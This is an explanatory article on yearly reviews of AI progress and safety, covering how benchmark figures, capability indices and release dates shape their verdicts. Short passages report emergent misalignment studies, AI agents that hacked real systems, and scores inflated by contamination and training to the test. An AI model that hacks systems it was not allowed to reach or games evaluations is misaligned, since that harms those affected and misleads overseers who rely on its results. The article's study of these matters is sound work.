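# Annual reviews of progress in AI capabilities and AI safety research

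## What an annual review of AI is, and who writes one

An annual review of artificial intelligence (AI) is a publication, usually one of a yearly series, that selects, summarises and judges developments in the field over a stated period. Some reviewers mainly follow capability, meaning what AI models can do when people use them well. Others follow research on making the models safe, or the conduct of the companies that build them. Reviewers include university staff, a venture capitalist, a scientific team advised by nominees of more than 30 countries, a small research consultancy, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and reporters writing for a general audience.

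### What reviewers write about

The basic event in these publications is the model release, when a developer makes a new or updated model available to people outside the company. A release can have two dates. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that OpenAI had earlier given a preview only to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time for capability assessments.

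Reviewers give most of their attention to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing code or operating a computer. Models don't stay at the frontier for long. GPT-4 was there in the spring of 2023. By March 2026, the leader on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, was Claude Opus 4.6, rated some 180 points higher than OpenAI's best model of early 2023. By October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) was already comparing Opus 4.6 with two successors.

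A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU-Pro, for instance, has more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, each with ten possible answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. In Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 91.2%, and the top fifteen models were within just over four points of each other.

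Evaluation is the broader term and covers any organised test of a model, including tests with no standard question set. Before a release, for example, a developer may test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their testing could not rule this out. It also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use.

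Alignment research is work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. One active area is the study of emergent misalignment, in which researchers train a model on one narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, and find that it also gives harmful advice on unrelated subjects. Alignment is only part of technical safety research, which also includes work such as monitoring and containing models whose goals are uncertain.

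### Neighbouring publications

Newsletters are the most similar to annual reviews among the many other kinds of writing that cover the same ground. In the July issue of their newsletter, Hiscott and colleagues covered the GPT-5.6 launch, new models from SpaceXAI and Meta, an open letter on economic disruption, the solution of a long-open mathematical problem and a newly published scenario of the future. Newsletter writers report events as they happen, while an annual reviewer must decide whether a release will still seem important in December. Benaich writes both a monthly newsletter and the yearly report.

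A survey paper gathers the literature on one subject, such as methods for detecting lies in model output, however far back it goes. Its authors usually write only one edition, and without a second that follows the same plan, readers can't use it to compare one year with the next.

Organisations also publish annual reports on themselves, which can look like reviews of the field. In its 2025 report, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recalls a time when DeepMind's game-playing systems were scientific marvels of little practical significance, and describes people with no technical background now building complex software (GovAI, 2026). But such reports are meant to account for the organisation's own year, and they discuss the wider field as context.

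The last related kind of publication is the tracker, a database or scoreboard that its keepers update continually. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a database of notable AI models, and its staff still add models to it, including old ones. Stanford HAI took its yearly model counts from a snapshot of this database dated 22 April 2026, and cautions that the totals might not match those it printed a year before. A tracker gives the best current answer about any past year, but only a review preserves what its authors knew and thought at the time, so that readers can later check whether the authors were right.

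Annual reviews overlap with continuously updated trackers. Benaich runs two trackers alongside the annual report, one of large AI computing clusters and one of how past predictions turned out. The Shallow Review team has considered replacing its yearly map of safety research with one updated in real time.

### The main kinds of review

The AI Index, a data compendium first published in 2017, is the oldest series covered here. It grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project to assess the field and its effects. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes it. The 2026 edition has more than 400 pages of charts and commentary, in nine chapters that range from research and technical performance to medicine, education and public opinion. Much of the data comes from other organizations, including Epoch AI (model counts), the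 consultancy McKinsey (a survey of companies) and the analytics firm Quid (investment figures). HAI names policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the public as its readers, and offers the raw data for download so that others can redraw or dispute the charts.

Benaich's *State of AI Report* is a curated slide report, free to download. Nathan Benaich founded Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and wrote the first five editions with Ian Hogarth. The first two came out at the end of June, in 2018 and 2019, and every later one in October. Early editions had a section on talent and none on safety. Recent ones cover research, industry, politics and safety, and close with predictions that Benaich grades later. The report is written for a broad audience. Its stated aim is to help more people understand the research, and readers can follow the slides,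 charts and brief comments without reading the papers.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a government-backed scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It originated at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the attending governments asked for a shared base of evidence. The first edition appeared in January 2025. The second followed on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India later that month, according to the announcement in PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition, and a secretariat inside the UK AI Security Institute supported the work, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a think tank's summary, gives the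 edition's length as 220 pages, with 1,451 references. Bengio and colleagues write for policymakers but make no policy recommendations.

The 2026 report also has a narrower scope than the 2025 report, which dealt with bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright. It covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of capability, so its omission of copyright doesn't show that copyright disputes died down. The change was partly intended to complement the work of a newer United Nations body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has since issued its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*.

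The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* is a survey of the field that Arb Research, a small consultancy, has produced towards the end of each year since 2023. It is a very long web post with an accompanying spreadsheet and website, and it groups the year's papers and posts under several dozen research agendas (lines of work that share an aim or a method). It is meant for newcomers who want to know their options and for researchers trying to find whoever is working on a given problem. The review is shallow in that its authors are not specialists in most of what they cover and spent about two hours on each entry.

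In a company scorecard, reviewers grade firms rather than research findings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, began one such scorecard, the AI Safety Index, in 2024 with six companies. For the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on a scale from A to F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the evidence as largely public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures. The institute publishes a web page with a table of grades, a two-page summary, and recommendations to each company by name, so the companies themselves are among the intended readers. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) calls the index semiannual, and recent editions have come out each July and December. It still belongs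 with the annual reviews because it has a stated period, a repeated format and a verdict at the end.

Personal essays are a looser form of annual review. Gavin Leech of Arb Research started an editorial for the 2025 Shallow Review that grew into a separate essay, published in December 2025. Essayists write for people who already follow the subject, and they can say outright whether the year went well and consider things for which no dataset exists. But they don't promise another edition or a consistent method, so their essays are hard to compare from year to year.

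The press publishes round-ups in December for readers who have followed AI only through headlines. A recent example is Euronews' *Rogue agents, shelved models and calls to slow down* (2026), by Servet Yanatma, which appeared on 9 December, three weeks before the year ended. Its opening summary highlights AI agents that hacked real systems, governments that clashed with AI companies, and leading laboratories that debated slowing down. All three are stories of conflict rather than test scores.

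### The calendar

Every review has a cut-off date, the last day whose events its authors take into account, and it often falls well before publication.

| Series | Publisher or lead author | First edition | Usual month | Latest edition | Cut-off of the latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Stanford HAI | 2017 | April | April 2026 (ninth) | End of 2025 for investment; March 2026 for Arena ratings; "early 2026" for benchmark scores |
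| State of AI Report | Benaich, Air Street Capital | 2018 | October | 8 October 2026 (ninth) | Close to the day of publication |
| International AI Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues, for the UK government | 2025 | January or February | 3 February 2026 (second) | Evidence published before December 2025 |
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | Arb Research | 2023 | November or December | December 2025 (third) | 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions |
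| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | 2024 | July and December | July 2026 (fourth) | 3 June 2026 |

The year on the cover therefore refers to different periods in different reviews. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Benaich's 2025 edition had come out on 9 October, too early to include it, but Bengio and colleagues list the model in a report dated 2026. Benaich's coverage of 2025 is split across two editions, while the AI Index for 2026 mostly covers 2025, with some results from the following winter.

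A single edition can also have more than one cut-off date. In the 2026 AI Index, McKinsey's figures on how companies use AI come from a survey that ran from 25 June to 29 July 2025, about eight months before the Arena ratings in the same volume. Eight months is a long time in AI. Stanford HAI cautions that models released since early 2026 may have beaten the scores it prints, and Benaich observes that models now approach the maximum score within months on benchmarks whose designers meant them to last for years.

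### Recording, selecting and judging

A review involves three jobs, and a reviewer can do one well and another badly. Recording means establishing that something happened, for instance that a model scored 91.2% on MMLU-Pro, and anyone can check a record against its source. Selecting means deciding what to include. Epoch AI's staff count a model as notable if it set a new standard, has historical significance or attracted many citations; the Shallow Review kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. Errors of selection are harder to catch, because every sentence may be accurate while something important is missing, and a reader can discover that only by looking at what other reviewers included. Judging means saying what the selected facts amount to, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about this. For example, they disagree about safety frameworks, the documents in which companies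 describe how they will manage the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and present this as an expansion of industry commitments. The Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to June 2026, also found companies publishing fuller frameworks, but concluded that these have "weak teeth" and that leading firms had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. The extra six months explain some of the difference but probably not most of it, since a count of documents doesn't measure how much they bind the companies that wrote them.

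## Model releases and benchmark scores as a record of the year

The AI Index relies more on numbers than the other main reviews. It counts the year's notable models and reports how the best models scored on benchmarks, and journalists often repeat the results as plain facts. Each figure depends on several choices, some made by the editors at Stanford HAI and some by outside organisations.

### How the AI Index turns a year into figures

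Stanford HAI bases its count of notable models on a list from Epoch AI, whose staff decide by hand which models qualify. It sorts a snapshot of the list by country, type of organisation and form of release. A model counts towards a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries can count twice. The current version of the Index lists 102 notable models for 2025, 93 of them from industry alone. OpenAI released 20, Google 14 and Anthropic seven, although Anthropic had the top-rated model on Arena by March 2026. The count measures activity more than importance, since a model that barely met Epoch AI's criteria counts as much as one that changed the field.

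The totals changed even after publication. Stanford HAI published the original version on 13 April, according to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026). That version used a snapshot from 12 February, with 95 notable models for 2025 and 98 for 2024. The current version uses a snapshot from 22 April, with 102 for 2025 and still 98 for 2024. The small fall had become a small rise, but the editors left in their statement that fewer notable models came out than the year before. The most recent year will probably look low in most editions, because Epoch AI's staff keep adding models to it.

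Comparing one edition with the next is even riskier. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count doubled from 15 to 30 and that the American count also grew, but Stanford HAI describes a decline in every major region. The 15 is probably the previous edition's figure for 2024, from before Epoch AI's staff added more of that year's models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) groups performance benchmarks by subject, including language, video, reasoning, coding, law and robotics. It keeps some old tests so that its charts can span a decade, and adds harder ones as scores rise. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo seemed to be one percentage point apart on a test called MMLU, but the gap was nine points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. The overview chart includes only tasks with a structured way of scoring, and the report acknowledges that these may not cover everything a model needs to do in real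 use.

One benchmark on that chart, SWE-bench Verified, is often cited in arguments about progress. It has 500 tasks, each based on a real problem reported in a Python project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a patch, or change to the code. It solves the task if the patch passes a set of automatic tests.

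The editors collect their scores from leaderboards, public repositories and the developers' own papers, blog posts and product announcements. Some scores come from independent testers, such as Epoch AI for advanced mathematics and Vals AI for law and finance. The editors assume that companies' self-reported results are accurate, but they mention cases in which outside testers got lower scores.

Leaderboards have a different weakness in that they omit new models until somebody tests them. On Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, the Index reports a top model score of 66%, compared with 74.4% for humans. But the only OpenAI and Anthropic models on that leaderboard are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and Google's entries are versions of Gemini 1.5. The gap may exist only because nobody had tested newer models.

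To put very different tests on one chart, the editors divide the best model's score in each year by a human score on the same test, the human baseline:

relative score = 100 × (best model's score ÷ human baseline)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 93.0% and expert validators 81.2%, which gives a relative score of about 115%. On MMMU, which combines college-level questions with diagrams and tables, the best model scored 88.2% and the best human expert 88.6%, which gives a relative score of just under 100%. To reach 100%, a model has to match the best expert on MMMU, but only the score for expert validators in general on GPQA Diamond.

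The "early 2026" cut-off for benchmark scores varies by benchmark. The series for GAIA, a test of general AI assistants, ends in September 2025, and the series for MathArena, a mathematics benchmark, ends in December 2025. Dates can also differ within a single page. For Vibe Code Bench, which tests whether models can build whole web applications, the text gives the leading model's score as 56.5%, while the chart gives it as 57.57% and shows a different set of models below it.

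### Choosing between rankings

Nathan Benaich also had many scores to draw on for the *State of AI Report 2026*, and used a few of them in the published summary to support a verdict. He describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He puts Anthropic ahead on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, and Google ahead on Arena "for now".

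Both rankings can be right, because they measure different things. Arena ranks models by people's votes, which, as Stanford HAI notes, can depend on an answer's length, its style or whether it came first, none of which makes it more likely to be correct. The leads are also small. Under the formula used for chess ratings, a model d points ahead should win 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons. In March 2026 Anthropic led Google by nine points and fourth-placed OpenAI by 22, so voters would have preferred its model about 51 times in 100 against Google's and 53 times in 100 against OpenAI's. With margins this small, a different company can take the lead without much change in what the models can do.

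Unlike the AI Index, Benaich also uses personal experience as evidence, and found Opus 5 worse to work with than Opus 4.6 but thought Opus 5.5 fixed the problem. A regular user may well notice a decline that benchmarks miss, but nobody else can check that judgement.

The two reviews largely agree about benchmarks. Benaich charts scores on last year's tests as they near their ceilings, and calls for new evaluations that show where models still differ and what they can reliably do.

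### When a higher score means less than it seems

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. MMLU-Pro was saturated by early 2026. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, was still in third place with 89.3%, just above Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than a year newer and led the voting on Arena. Benchmarks can also saturate quickly. The top accuracy on MathArena rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December, which left at most three points for later models to gain.

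Faulty questions put the real ceiling on benchmark scores below 100%. The AI Index reports that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. It credits this figure to a study by Truong and colleagues, who used statistics to flag suspicious questions for experts to check. But the experts probably found 42 faulty questions among the 50 most suspicious ones, which isn't enough to work out the fault rate of the whole set. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious items that turn out to be faulty. Some of the plotted values, such as 23% and 31%, can't be shares of 50 questions, though they could be counts. And 42 out of 50 is 84%, exactly the best precision that the AI Index quotes for the method.

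Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, raises scores without any gain in skill. SWE-bench Verified is vulnerable because its tasks come from public code that many developers use for training. OpenAI, which helped create the benchmark, reports in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* that every frontier model it examined could reproduce original human fixes that serve as the reference answers. It also found tests that reject correct patches. Reproducing a fix from memory is good evidence of contamination, but it doesn't show how many points the models gained.

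An experiment on planning comes closer to measuring such an effect. Researchers gave GPT-5 a set of 360 problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order, then the same problems with their descriptions scrambled to disguise their structure. The results that Stanford HAI prints add up to 205 problems solved by GPT-5 in the normal wording and 152 in the scrambled one. LAMA, a conventional planning program that searches through possible moves, solved 204 both times. GPT-5's score fell by about a quarter when the wording became unfamiliar. This doesn't prove that it had seen the answers, but a reviewer with only the first result would have judged it level with LAMA.

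Developers can also train for a test without using its questions. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and that some people's job is to raise the score on this benchmark. Outsiders can't easily tell how far such training carries over to other work, but a small experiment shows how it can fail to. Stanford HAI recounts that Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial images of clocks. The models got better at reading the kinds of clock they had practised on, but not at reading clocks in real photographs or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands.

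A score can rise even when the model stays the same. To work on a coding task, a model needs software around it, often called a scaffold or harness, that lets it open files, run programs and see the results. Benaich cites a controlled study of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, in which researchers changed only the tools, background information and feedback available to it. Its success rate on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. With so few tasks, chance might account for some of the gain, but probably not most of it. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, saw the same effect in February 2026. According to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*, it upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the limits on how much text a model could use, and scores improved significantly when it re-tested key models. The default graph now leaves out the older runs, because plotting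 them with the newer ones would have made the upgrade look like progress in the models.

Whether better tools count as progress depends on what a review is for. Someone who uses AI to write software benefits from the whole system and has no reason to care which part improved. But a reviewer who wants to know how much the year's models improved has to compare them using the same tools, and can't do that with scores that companies announce for their own models with their own tools.

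The scoring rule may also be more lenient than the people who would have to use the work. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts, and these four judged many of the patches that had passed the automatic tests not good enough. They could object to poor code quality or damage elsewhere in the program, as well as failure to fix the problem. They also approved only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had accepted in the past, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divides each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

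Most benchmark scores measure how often a model succeeds on a single try, which can hide unreliability. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will answer correctly five times in a row only 86% of the time. The chance of a whole run without errors is more useful to someone who gives a model hundreds of small jobs without checking each one.

### SWE-bench Verified: 80.9% or nearly 100%?

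Epoch AI reports that the organisers of a survey forecasting AI progress in 2025 settled the final score on SWE-bench Verified at 80.9%. News coverage of the AI Index, however, gave the impression that models had nearly solved the benchmark that year. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026), for example, reports that performance rose "from 60 to nearly 100 percent in a single year". The difference of almost 20 points is large for a test with 500 fixed tasks and an automatic scoring rule.

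The higher figure came from the Index's own summary, not from the journalists. OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* reprints a summary of the Index with the same rise, "from 60% to near 100%", and no mention of a human baseline. The claim comes from the overview chart in the chapter on technical performance, where every value is a percentage of the human baseline. In that chapter, the editors also list SWE-bench Verified among the tests on which models are still below human level. They have reworded the summary in the current version of the Index, where performance rises to near 100% "of meeting the human baseline". They also corrected at least one other figure between versions, lowering from 12 million to 1.2 million the estimated number of people whose drinking water would equal GPT-4o's yearly water use.

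The plain scores in the same chapter are much lower. Claude Opus 4.5 led in February 2026 with 76.8%. The 80.9% matches a score for the same model on another leaderboard, LLM Stats, where all the results come from the developers, according to an extract on the claim-checking site Lenz. The four-point difference is probably due to the test set-up. Stanford HAI's chart uses only results obtained with the same standard set of tools for every model, while developers can choose tools that suit their own models.

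The date helps explain why the misreading seemed plausible, though it doesn't explain the original gap, since the lower of the two plain scores is also the later one. Two days after the Index came out, LLM Stats ranked Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview first with 93.9%. By June, Claude Fable 5 led with 95.0%, according to *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) by the consultancy Digital Applied, though 99 of the 100 entries on that leaderboard were self-reported. Anyone who looked up the benchmark that summer would have found scores close to 100%, but those scores belonged to models released after 2025.

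| Figure | Where it appears | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Close to 100%" | Stanford HAI, overview chart | 2025 | Best model as a percentage of the human baseline |
| 80.9% | Epoch AI, on the forecasting survey | End of 2025 | Share of tasks solved |
| 76.8% | Stanford HAI, coding section | February 2026 | Share of tasks solved, with the same tools for every model |
| 93.9% | Lenz, quoting LLM Stats | April 2026 | Share of tasks solved, as reported by the developer |
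| 95.0% | Digital Applied | June 2026 | Share of tasks solved, as reported by the developer |

The best explanation is therefore that the scores are relative to a human baseline, which the summary left out. But if 80.9% of tasks is 95% to 99% of the human level, people must solve about 82% to 85% of them, and it isn't obvious where that number would come from. Every task has a human fix that serves as the reference answer, so measured by those fixes the baseline would be 100%, and the "close to 100%" for 2025 would be wrong. A baseline in the eighties would have to come from a separate test of programmers, and LLM Stats, for one, lists no human score.

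The starting point of 60% is also uncertain. When the forecasting survey opened, the best score was 55.0%, which is about 66% of a baseline in that range. The organisers soon raised the starting figure to 71.7% to include OpenAI's o3. Stanford HAI can't have used o3's score for 2024, because 71.7% is 60% of about 120%, and people can't solve more than 100% of the tasks. Yet the editors did count o3 as a late-2024 model on GPQA. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 26 points in 2025 if measured from 55.0%, but by nine if measured from o3's score.

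## Combined measures of capability, and whether a year was faster than the last

Even if everyone agrees that the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0% to 80.9% in 2025, that rise alone doesn't show whether progress was faster than in 2024. The gain on a benchmark depends on how hard the test is as well as on how much the models improved.

Suppose that a developer releases one model a year, that three successive models have abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on some scale, and that their scores follow this rule:

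score = logistic(slope × (ability − difficulty))

The logistic function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty, and flattens out towards 0% and 100%. With a slope of 1, the models get these scores on an easy test of difficulty 0 and a hard test of difficulty 3:

| Model's ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
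|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% |

Ability rose by the same amount each year, but the yearly gain shrinks from 15 points to 7 on the easy test and grows from 15 points to 23 on the hard one. A reviewer who follows one test from its release until saturation will tend to see a speed-up and then a slowdown, even if the pace of research never changed. To compare years, reviewers need a scale that accounts for the difficulty of the tests. Gavin Leech used three such scales in his essay on 2025.

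### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI introduced its Capabilities Index in October 2025 because saturation had made it hard to compare frontier models by any single benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It uses the formula above to predict a model's average score on a whole benchmark from the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope. The researchers used a computer to find the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

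This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Suppose one model scored 88% on the easy test in the example and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, its ability is two units above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the hard test, so the hard test must be three units harder. A model that took only the easy test and got 88% then has the same ability as one that took only the hard test and got 27%. The method needs many models with results on several benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three or fewer.

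The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI's published index rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capability. The index also uses each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort.

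One more unit of ability on the original scale multiplies a model's odds of success (successes divided by failures) by about 2.7 on a test with a slope of 1. A straight line on the index therefore means the odds grow by a constant factor each year. This is a useful definition of steady progress, but it is a convention, because nothing in the data shows that the step from 130 to 140 represents as much ability as the step from 140 to 150.

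The index also treats ability as a single number, which is only an approximation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks, which lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would count it twice. Contamination and faulty questions in the underlying tests affect the index too.

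### METR's time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time that people need for it. Its staff estimate how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve to the results:

chance of success = logistic(slope × (log of time horizon − log of human task time))

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. The model had an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 1 hour 10 minutes. On the curve through those two points, it would complete about 91% of 15-minute tasks and 33% of 40-hour tasks. The model may take far less time than a human to do the same task. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to check, so a 12-hour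 horizon does not mean that a model can take over any job lasting 12 hours.

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew just over threefold a year. A later analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025, or more than tenfold growth a year. It also warns that the tasks are all in coding, where the companies concentrate their efforts. METR has had trouble keeping up, and by December 2026 its home page included a post whose title described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

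Time horizons grow exponentially while the Epoch index grows linearly, but the two results are compatible. Ho and colleagues found that a model's ability on their scale predicts the logarithm of its time horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). By their formula, a year's progress at the average rate of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. A reviewer who plots horizons in hours will therefore see growth accelerate even when the index rises at a steady rate.

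### ADeLe

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced the ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote guides for rating a question's demands on 18 scales, from level 0 to level 5 and above. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it takes. GPT-4o then used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, the model's ratings agreed well with theirs (correlations of 0.75 to 0.94).

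To measure one ability, the researchers use questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for that ability, and plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand. The model's score is the level at which a logistic curve fitted to these rates crosses 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Leech explains level L as an ability that about one person in 10^L has, so level 3 would be one in 1,000 and 4.3 about one in 20,000.

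A model's average score can change a great deal while its ability stays the same. Llama averaged 62% on the natural-science questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower this average to below 40% without changing Llama's success rate at each level or its ability score of 4.3. Under their method, adding new models doesn't change the older models' scores either. It can on the Epoch index, because all the models are fitted together. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scores 134.9 in one Epoch AI table and 135.8 in another.

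ADeLe's scale for the length of a task rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, and Leech regards METR's time horizon as a special case of it. ADeLe produces 18 numbers instead of one, which is a disadvantage for an annual reviewer. Leech averaged them, with more weight on the abilities that best predict success, although Lexin Zhou, the paper's first author, had pointed out that they can't strictly be combined.

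### Leech's verdict on 2025

In "AI in 2025: gestalt", Leech used these scales to ask whether capability had grown faster than the trend. He compared the year's rate of change with past jumps between models and concluded that 2025 was at least as fast as earlier years. To reach that conclusion, he had to ignore the Epoch index's value for GPT-2, a model from 2019. Two runs of the calculation had put it at 48 and at 85, while other values varied by less than four points. GPT-2 probably fails nearly all the questions on most of the benchmarks, so there is little data for estimating its ability. The 37-point difference is larger than the whole gap between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, so if GPT-2 is included, later progress can look fast or slow depending on which run is used.

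Leech distrusts these three measures less than other benchmarks, but he does not want readers to defer to them, and he warns that companies have strong reasons to push up any number that people watch. He thought ADeLe had escaped this pressure only because hardly anyone knew about it.

He also gives reasons to think that 2025 was slower than the scores suggest. One is that rising scores combine real general improvement with contamination, training aimed at particular test sets, training on narrow tasks, and cheating by people. He thinks it reasonable, with low confidence, to attribute an equal share of the rise to each of these five factors, which would mean that only a fifth of the apparent progress was general. He offers no method for checking this guess.

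Another reason concerns pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI used roughly ten times as much computation on GPT-4.5 as Meta used on Llama 3.1 405B, yet withdrew the model within months. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Epoch AI's index, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Leech doesn't conclude that larger pretraining runs had stopped working, but he estimates that developers got about 30 times more for their money from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on problems and rewarded when an automatic check confirms its answer. It remained unclear how far such training helps with tasks that no program can check.

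Leech also took the race between companies as weak evidence that AI was not yet accelerating AI research much. If AI had been speeding up a leading developer's research, that developer's lead should have grown. Instead, OpenAI lost its lead, and several companies were close together by the end of the year.

On the other hand, he noted that the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from 4% to 12%, and that he began using language models for real work in May. He also suspected that the public was not seeing the best models. Companies served cheaper versions to save money, and OpenAI had not released an experimental model that did well in mathematics and programming contests.

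He concluded that AI had become "much more impressive but not proportionally more useful". Models had improved on what developers deliberately worked on, such as coding and vision, but not hugely on everything else. The three measures can support only the first half of this conclusion, because none of them measures usefulness. For the second half, he relied on his own experience, polls and economic studies, including a St Louis Fed estimate that generative AI saved 1.4% of all working time.

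### When the speed-up began

Whether one calendar year looks faster than the last can depend on a few weeks' difference in a model's release date. In Epoch AI's index values to December 2025, GPT-4 has the top score at the end of 2023, at 125.8. OpenAI's o1 raised the top score to 142.3 on 17 December 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 154.0 in November 2025. The top score therefore rose by 16.5 points in 2024 and 11.7 in 2025, which makes 2025 the slower year. But if OpenAI had released o1 three weeks later, the gains would have been 10.6 and 17.6, and 2025 would have looked much faster. Leech noticed a related problem with o1, which he thought OpenAI had held back for a long time before release. The scores are also uncertain estimates, with a range for GPT-4 of 114.6 to 132.7.

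Researchers can avoid much of this by fitting trends over several years and looking for a change in slope. Ho and colleagues found one in April 2024, when growth at the frontier nearly doubled, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They also tested the method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to look for other evidence.

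METR's time horizons also began to grow faster in 2024, though estimates of the change vary. Epoch AI calculated an acceleration of 40% from October 2024. METR had earlier identified a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four, which would be an acceleration of 75%. The two measures aren't fully independent, since developers may have been improving their models on kinds of task that both include.

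Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability, using only the earlier data each time, and tested how well each curve predicted later results. The Epoch index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit for these measures was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started with a jump and rose two to three times as fast as the other. However, several curves that keep getting steeper fitted nearly as well, so the data could not show whether progress had settled at a new pace or was still speeding up.

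The fourth measure, from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. One reason may be that developers had not concentrated on training models for the test's conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Another may be that only about a year of WeirdML results came from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The first explanation would support Leech's view that models improved most in the areas developers targeted. Epoch AI likewise cautions that its three accelerating measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers.

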